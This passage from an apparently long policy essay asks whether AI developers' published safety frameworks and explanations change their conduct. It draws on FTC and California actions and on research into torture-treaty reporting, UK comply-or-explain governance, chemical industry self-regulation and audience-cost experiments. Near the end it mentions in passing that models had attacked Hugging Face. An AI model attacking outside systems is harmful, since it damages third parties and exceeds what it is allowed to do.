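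In October 2026 the Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. The Commission had not accused either company of breaking the law. Any case it brought would apply nationwide and would not depend on the state AI laws that the Trump administration wants to displace.

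### Whether liability makes developers say less

A lawyer who has read Bonta's complaint might advise a developer to replace "we monitor every test" with "we apply appropriate oversight". Courts seldom punish companies for vaguely praising their own conduct, because no reasonable reader takes such praise as a statement of fact.

Nike's case is evidence that liability can make a company say less, at least for a time. After the 2002 ruling, Nike withheld its annual corporate responsibility report and said it was limiting what it told Californians about such matters. It was then asking the United States Supreme Court to overturn the ruling, so it had a reason to make the harm conspicuous. Nike resumed reporting in 2005, with a document that named its suppliers' factories, although the ruling still stood. It may have done so because its critics and customers kept asking for information.

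The signs among AI developers are mixed. OpenAI left its instruction to halt development out of the framework it wrote for SB 53, which fits the worry, but it did so months before Bonta sued. The state says OpenAI also became guarded once investigators were asking questions. Bonta then publicised the one striking figure OpenAI had given him, and other companies will have noticed. His suit was less than three weeks old in early December, too recent to have changed the system cards and risk reports that developers publish.

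A separate suit may discourage candour more than Bonta's. In November four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, also under section 17200. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the companies' own warnings at length, including Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that AI will go "really, really badly". The groups write that the companies "are not wrong", and ask the court to stop them for that reason. A developer can avoid Bonta's charge of deception by describing its weaknesses accurately, but these plaintiffs use such descriptions against developers.

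Unlike Bonta, private plaintiffs may sue under this law only if they have lost money or property through the challenged practice, a limit California voters adopted in 2004. If Bonta's suit succeeds, developers will be safest publishing neither reassurances nor warnings, as far as the law allows.

The law does not always allow it, because SB 53 requires a minimum of disclosure, and a company that sells shares to the public can be liable to investors for leaving out an important risk. The groups also quote Anthropic's amended prospectus of 10 November, in which the company warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic declared its research threshold met in the same prospectus, so it made its frankest statement about its own position in a document where it could be liable for omissions as well as false statements.

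## What has been measured where self-explanation is older

Anthropic and OpenAI have kept some of their published promises and loosened others, but two companies over three years provide too little evidence to show whether explaining themselves changed what they did. Governments that joined human rights treaties, companies listed in London and American chemical makers have been explaining themselves for much longer, and researchers have compared those that did so often or well with the rest. Psychologists and political scientists have also run experiments in which they choose who has to give a reason, which makes the effect of giving one easier to see.

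### Governments that report on torture

The Convention against Torture requires a state to report on how it carries out the treaty within a year of joining, and then at least every four years. The Committee against Torture, made up of independent experts elected by the member states, questions the government's representatives about the report in person and publishes recommendations. It has no power to punish, and many governments ignore the schedule. By the end of 2017, 25 of the 162 member states had never sent a first report and another 37 were overdue on a later one.

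Creamer and Simmons (2019), in *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?*, tested whether states that went through this process more often came to treat people better. They collected the record of reports and reviews for 154 member states from 1988 to 2014. They measured conduct with political scientist Christopher Fariss's score, which covers killings, disappearances and arbitrary detention as well as torture. The score is the number of standard deviations a country is above or below the average for all countries and years in a given year.

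A simple comparison of reviewed and unreviewed states would be misleading, because a government that already means to stop torture may also be readier to report. Creamer and Simmons therefore estimated how likely each state was to undergo a review in each year, given its wealth, political institutions, past human rights record, neighbours' reporting and earlier reviews. They then gave more weight to the cases that were unlikely according to these estimates. In the basic version of the method, a state that had a one in five chance of a review and underwent one counts five times, while a reviewed state that had a four in five chance counts 1.25 times. Creamer and Simmons used a variant that keeps the weights close to one. If the estimates are good, the weighted groups of reviewed and unreviewed states no longer differ in these traits, so the traits cannot explain a difference in what the states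 did later.

The estimated gain from a single review was 0.15 on the score, which was barely distinguishable from zero, and in other versions of the model it was indistinguishable from zero. The history of reviews mattered more. A state with one additional review scored about 0.235 higher two years later than a state without it. For comparison, Ukraine's score rose by 0.185 between 2004 and 2005, after the Orange Revolution.

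The weighting can balance only differences that have been measured, so Creamer and Simmons tested how their result would change if the reviewed states would have scored somewhat higher even without review. The effect stopped being statistically significant at the usual level once this hidden advantage reached about 0.1, which is less than half the size of the effect. They think a larger advantage is unlikely. But a government's will to reform is very hard to measure, and an advantage of 0.1 is only a little more than half of what Ukraine gained in one year, so the finding is good evidence but not conclusive.

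Many of the reports were poor. *Ratification, Reporting and Rights* (2015), an earlier article by the same two researchers, found that more democratic governments write better reports and that autocracies often whitewash theirs. The researchers argue that even an evasive report can help, because it gives others an occasion to respond. Between 2007 and 2014, the Committee typically received more than five "shadow reports" for each official one, from human rights groups and national institutions giving their own account of the facts. Newspapers in fifteen Latin American countries wrote more about the treaty in the year of a review and the year after.

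Legislators used the recommendations too, though slowly. In 2009 the Committee told Chile to bring its definition of torture into line with the treaty. The president proposed a bill that September, but it never left the lower house. Ten deputies, citing the Committee, introduced another in 2014, which became law in 2016 without the article that would have ruled out amnesties for torturers. Creamer and Simmons claim only that the Committee gave politicians who already wanted such laws something authoritative to quote, not that it caused the laws. They chose Latin America because its press and civil society were free enough for this to work, and they expect much less from stable autocracies.

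The pair also studied reporting on women's rights and again found that it led to changes in domestic policy, according to *Assessing International Progress on Women's Rights*, a summary of that research. This extends the result to another treaty, but it is not an independent replication because the same researchers produced it.

### Companies that comply or explain

Britain's code of corporate governance is much closer to what AI developers do, because it lets a company depart from a rule if it gives its reasons. From 1998 the Combined Code set out how a listed company should run its board. For example, the chairman should not also be the chief executive, and directors' contracts should need no more than a year's notice. A company that departed from these rules had to say why in its annual report, and it was up to shareholders to judge the explanation.

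Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2005), in *Corporate Governance in the UK*, read the annual reports of 245 large non-financial companies from the end of 1998 to the middle of 2004 and checked them against eight provisions of the code. Companies followed the provisions in 85 per cent of cases. The rate rose from 77 to 91 per cent over the period, and the biggest gains came on the two provisions that were new or much stricter than in the previous code.

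Companies gave no explanation for 17 per cent of the remaining 1,576 departures, which broke the only rule the code imposed. The researchers sorted the explanations by whether they contained anything specific to the company that a reader could verify. Reuters explained in 1999 that it had not named a senior independent director because it considered "such an appointment to be unnecessary at present", which any company could have written about any provision. GlaxoSmithKline defended long notice periods in 2002 by linking them to contract terms that stopped executives who left from taking its intellectual property to a rival. For most provisions, companies gave a specific reason for only about two departures in ten.

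Shares in companies that complied or gave specific reasons for departing returned over 12 percentage points a year more than shares in companies that departed with a vague reason or none, after adjustment for company size and the ratio of book value to market value. Arcot and colleagues took this as evidence that investors were not paying attention to the explanations. If investors had read them, they would have sold shares in the badly explained companies straight away, prices would have dropped at once, and there would have been no later difference in returns. Poor explanations were a sign of poorly run companies, and shareholders lost money by missing it, but managers suffered little for writing them.

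The companies' behaviour fits this reading. Most kept the same explanation year after year until they switched to full compliance, which suggests that any pressure on them was to comply rather than to explain better. Companies that stopped complying usually gave no reason. Only one in the sample gave a specific reason for stopping that wasn't temporary.

Shareholders in the supermarket chain Morrison did act, but apparently only after a profit warning. The company broke six of the eight provisions and had no non-executive directors, and its report said only that the directors were "mindful" of the code. In July 2004, after buying a rival, Morrison issued the first profit warning in its 106 years. It appointed its first non-executive director the following March and four more by September.

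The study measured whether a reason was specific, not whether it was good. Its sample came from companies in the share index at the end of 2003, so it leaves out firms that had failed or shrunk by then. The returns were also not adjusted for momentum, the tendency of rising shares to keep rising for a while, and the paper concedes that this probably matters. The 12-point gap is therefore less secure than the counts of missing and empty explanations.

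The version Arcot and colleagues published in 2010 also reports rising compliance and frequent use of standard explanations. According to Hinks (2015), in *More scrutiny on the way for 'comply or explain'*, the regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, found that 94 per cent of companies in 2014 met every provision or all but one or two, and its chairman announced that it would look more closely at the explanations given by the others. In *From principles to prosperity*, published by Britain's Institute of Directors, a former supporter of the system who had worked at the investment firm Standard Life Investments argues that it has passed its "sell-by date". Large index funds hold shares in thousands of companies and cannot read each one's reasons, so a company that departs from any of the 41 provisions of the 2024 code risks criticism whatever it writes.

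So the British code turned voluntary provisions into something close to a de facto standard, but the companies' explanations contributed little to that. It worked because every company answered the same list of questions, written by somebody else, and investors could count departures from the code without reading the reasons for them.

### Chemical plants that promised improvement

AI developers write their own frameworks, and American chemical companies did something similar through their trade association. In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of principles and over a hundred management practices that every member had to adopt. The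 practices required a company to have, for example, a programme for reducing waste, but did not set how much waste it should cut. Each member assessed its own progress once a year, in a report its chief executive signed. No outsider had to check these reports, and the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members polluted less as a result. They used 1987–1996 data on 3,606 plants from the federal Toxic Release Inventory, in which factories report how much they emit of each listed chemical. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, using the smallest spill that the law requires a company to report. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They compared each plant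 with others of its size in the same branch of the industry.

Dirtier companies were more likely to be members of Responsible Care. The industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half, but after 1990 members improved more slowly than non-members relative to their branch of the industry. Members were improving no faster than they had before the program began, while non-members sped up. King and Lenox suggest that membership may have worked as a "smoke screen" that made good and bad companies look alike and took the pressure off the bad ones.

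When they compared each company only with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer significant, partly because the method relies on companies joining or leaving, and few did after 1990. They also cautioned that members may have counted their emissions more honestly in the early years, which would make them look dirtier. They were more confident that Responsible Care had not made members improve faster than others.

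In 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger used data up to 2001 and found a worse result. Plants of participating companies emitted about 16 per cent more, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants of other companies. A trade association official had already replied to King and Lenox in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), saying that the association had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a mandatory security programme that third parties would verify. King later wrote, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that according to a federal report the research had played a direct part in improving the industry's programme. He thinks such programmes work when campaigners or the threat of regulation can discipline members and when someone impartial evaluates them. Without this they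 tend to fail, because the damage from one company's failure often falls on the whole industry, as Lenox (2004) points out in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, so each member is tempted to leave the effort to the others.

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, found conditions under which companies kept their promises to regulate themselves. They followed American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, some of which had committed to policing their own compliance. Those plants were more likely to follow through if regulators were closely watching them and their competitors, and if they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to follow through.

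It is surprising that threats did not help, since watching did. A plausible explanation is that a company that commits under threat mainly wants the threat to go away, and signing achieves that. The plants chose whether to commit, so some of the difference may come from the kind of company that volunteers. Short and Toffel studied promises to obey a law that inspectors were already enforcing, whereas Responsible Care members promised things that no inspector was checking. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can add to traditional enforcement but cannot replace it.

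### Leaders who give a reason for backing down

Political scientists have measured how the public reacts when leaders break their word. An audience cost is the support a leader loses at home by threatening another country and then doing nothing. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, was the first to observe it directly. He gave more than a thousand American adults a story in which one country invades another. Some read that the president had said the United States would stay out, and that it did. Others read that the president had threatened to push the invaders back and then did nothing. The United States stayed out in both versions, so any difference in opinion had to come from the empty threat. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher among those who read about the threat, and the gap grew the further the president had escalated before backing down.

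Several researchers have since narrowed this result. In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, Trager and Vavreck object that Tomz did not compare the support a president loses by backing down with the support lost by going to war, and a president who would lose more by fighting still has reason to back down. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard argued in 2011 that real leaders seldom make threats clear enough that backing down would be obvious, and that the public cares more about whether a policy is sensible than whether it is consistent. Chaudoin (2012) ran a similar experiment about trade agreements. People with no opinion on trade reacted when they learned that their leader had broken an agreement, but those who already favoured or opposed free trade hardly did.

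Most promises in AI safety are promises to hold back. Jack Levy and colleagues studied presidents' promises of this kind in *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory*. They found that people punish a president who promises to stay out of a conflict and then enters it, as expected if people dislike inconsistency itself, but that they punish an empty threat more. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that public disapproval will hold a company to a pause.

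In *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012), Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz tested whether a president's reason for backing down from a threat affects how much support the president loses. They varied the president's party, the reaction of Congress and the explanation. Party mattered little, but a president who said new information had shown that intervention was no longer in the national interest lost much less support than one who simply backed down.

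This means that a company's practice of explaining itself can weaken its promises. Suppose that keeping a promise would cost a developer $6 million in delayed sales, while breaking it would cost $10 million in lost customers and staff if done silently and $4 million if done with a persuasive explanation. The developer would then break the promise only if it could explain itself persuasively. Anthropic's detailed reasons for dropping its pause may have similarly softened the reaction of the two GovAI researchers who came round to the change.

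Whether that is bad depends on whether the reason is true. A president should not fight a pointless war just to be consistent, and a developer that learns its safeguard does not work should replace it. But the people in the experiment could not check the president's new information. An audience that cannot tell a good reason from a fluent one will be equally lenient toward both.

The experiment also ended after one decision, so it could not detect the kind of constraint that Frederick Schauer described, where a stated reason commits its author in later cases. Giving a reason may make the present departure easier and the next one harder, if somebody remembers the reason. In the torture reviews, where the Committee had its earlier recommendations in front of it, a single round of explanation had very little effect, and most of the effect came from repetition.

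### Reasons that come before the decision and after it

Having to explain itself may also change what a government or company decides. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, reviews the psychological experiments on this question. In a typical one, by Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger (1989), people gave their views on controversial issues, and some expected to have to justify those views to another person. Their responses depended on what they knew and when they knew it.

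- People who knew what the listener thought moved their own opinions towards the listener's.
- People who did not know the listener's opinion, and had not yet stated their own, considered more sides of the question.
- People who had already stated an opinion before learning that they must justify it became defensive and thought up more reasons for what they had said.

Lerner and Tetlock concluded that having to justify oneself improves thinking only under particular conditions. People must learn that they will have to explain themselves before they form an opinion, and they must not know the audience's views. The audience must be well informed, care about accuracy, care more about how people reached the judgement than about the result, and have a legitimate reason to ask. Under other conditions, expecting to explain oneself can leave thinking no better or make some biases worse.

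Most of these experiments used students and small tasks, with little at stake. A review that describes studies without pooling their numbers also depends on the reviewers' judgement. A company board with billions of dollars at stake in a release may behave differently, but it is at least as likely to become defensive, since it has more to lose.

### Which conditions hold for AI developers

Explaining oneself was associated with better conduct when the same audience kept returning, when someone who knew the subject could contradict the explanation, and when people knew before making a decision that they would be expected to justify it.

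AI developers do have repeat readers. Developers publish a system card with each major model, and Anthropic published two risk reports between February and August 2026, whereas one round of review by the Committee against Torture takes four years. Critics have also held developers to earlier explanations, as the Midas Project did with OpenAI. But these readers can't make developers answer questions, while a government that takes part in a Committee review has to send officials to answer them. OpenAI, for example, could decline to say whether the models that had attacked Hugging Face were Critical.

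METR's work on Anthropic is the closest equivalent in AI to the reviews that Creamer and Simmons studied. Anthropic declared its research threshold met after METR had judged it plausible that the company's models had crossed it. One would expect this if repeated review worked, but Anthropic gave its own forecasts and rate of progress as the reason. Readers of other developers' accounts have no such reviewer. Like the people in Levendusky and Horowitz's survey, they can only accept or reject the reason they are given.

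AI developers also lack a common list of questions like the one that made the British code effective. An investor could quickly see that Morrison broke six provisions out of eight. Someone comparing Meta with Google DeepMind must first work out what each company promised, in documents that define their thresholds differently. The European Union's Code of Practice might supply such a list for its signatories, but the public will see at most summaries of their answers.

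Official scrutiny has grown quickly. With California's lawsuit and the Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas, regulators are now watching several developers at once, and Short and Toffel found that companies were more likely to follow through on their commitments under that kind of scrutiny. They also found that companies were less likely to follow through when they had committed under threat, which is less hopeful for the frameworks that developers revised as legal deadlines approached. The comparison is loose, because a general statute is a milder pressure than a threat against a particular factory.

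Dirtier chemical companies were more likely to join Responsible Care, probably for cover, whereas most of the AI developers with published frameworks received better grades from outside experts than those without. This comparison is partly circular, because the experts gave credit for publishing a framework. Still, it gives less reason to suspect that the frameworks are mainly cover for the worst companies.

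Developers fall furthest short on the timing of their reasons. They know long before deciding on a release that they will have to justify it in a system card. By the time they write the card, however, they have spent heavily on the model and told customers or investors to expect it, and Lerner and Tetlock's review suggests that people in that position look for reasons to go ahead. The law requires even less for changes to the rules themselves, because SB 53 lets the justification follow the change, when nobody can influence the decision. Anthropic must consult its Long-Term Benefit Trust in advance, but the Trust is not a public audience.

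OpenAI came closer with Astra than most companies have with any model, since outsiders had almost four weeks to object between its first warning and the release. But they had only two days to dispute its conclusion that the safeguards were sufficient.
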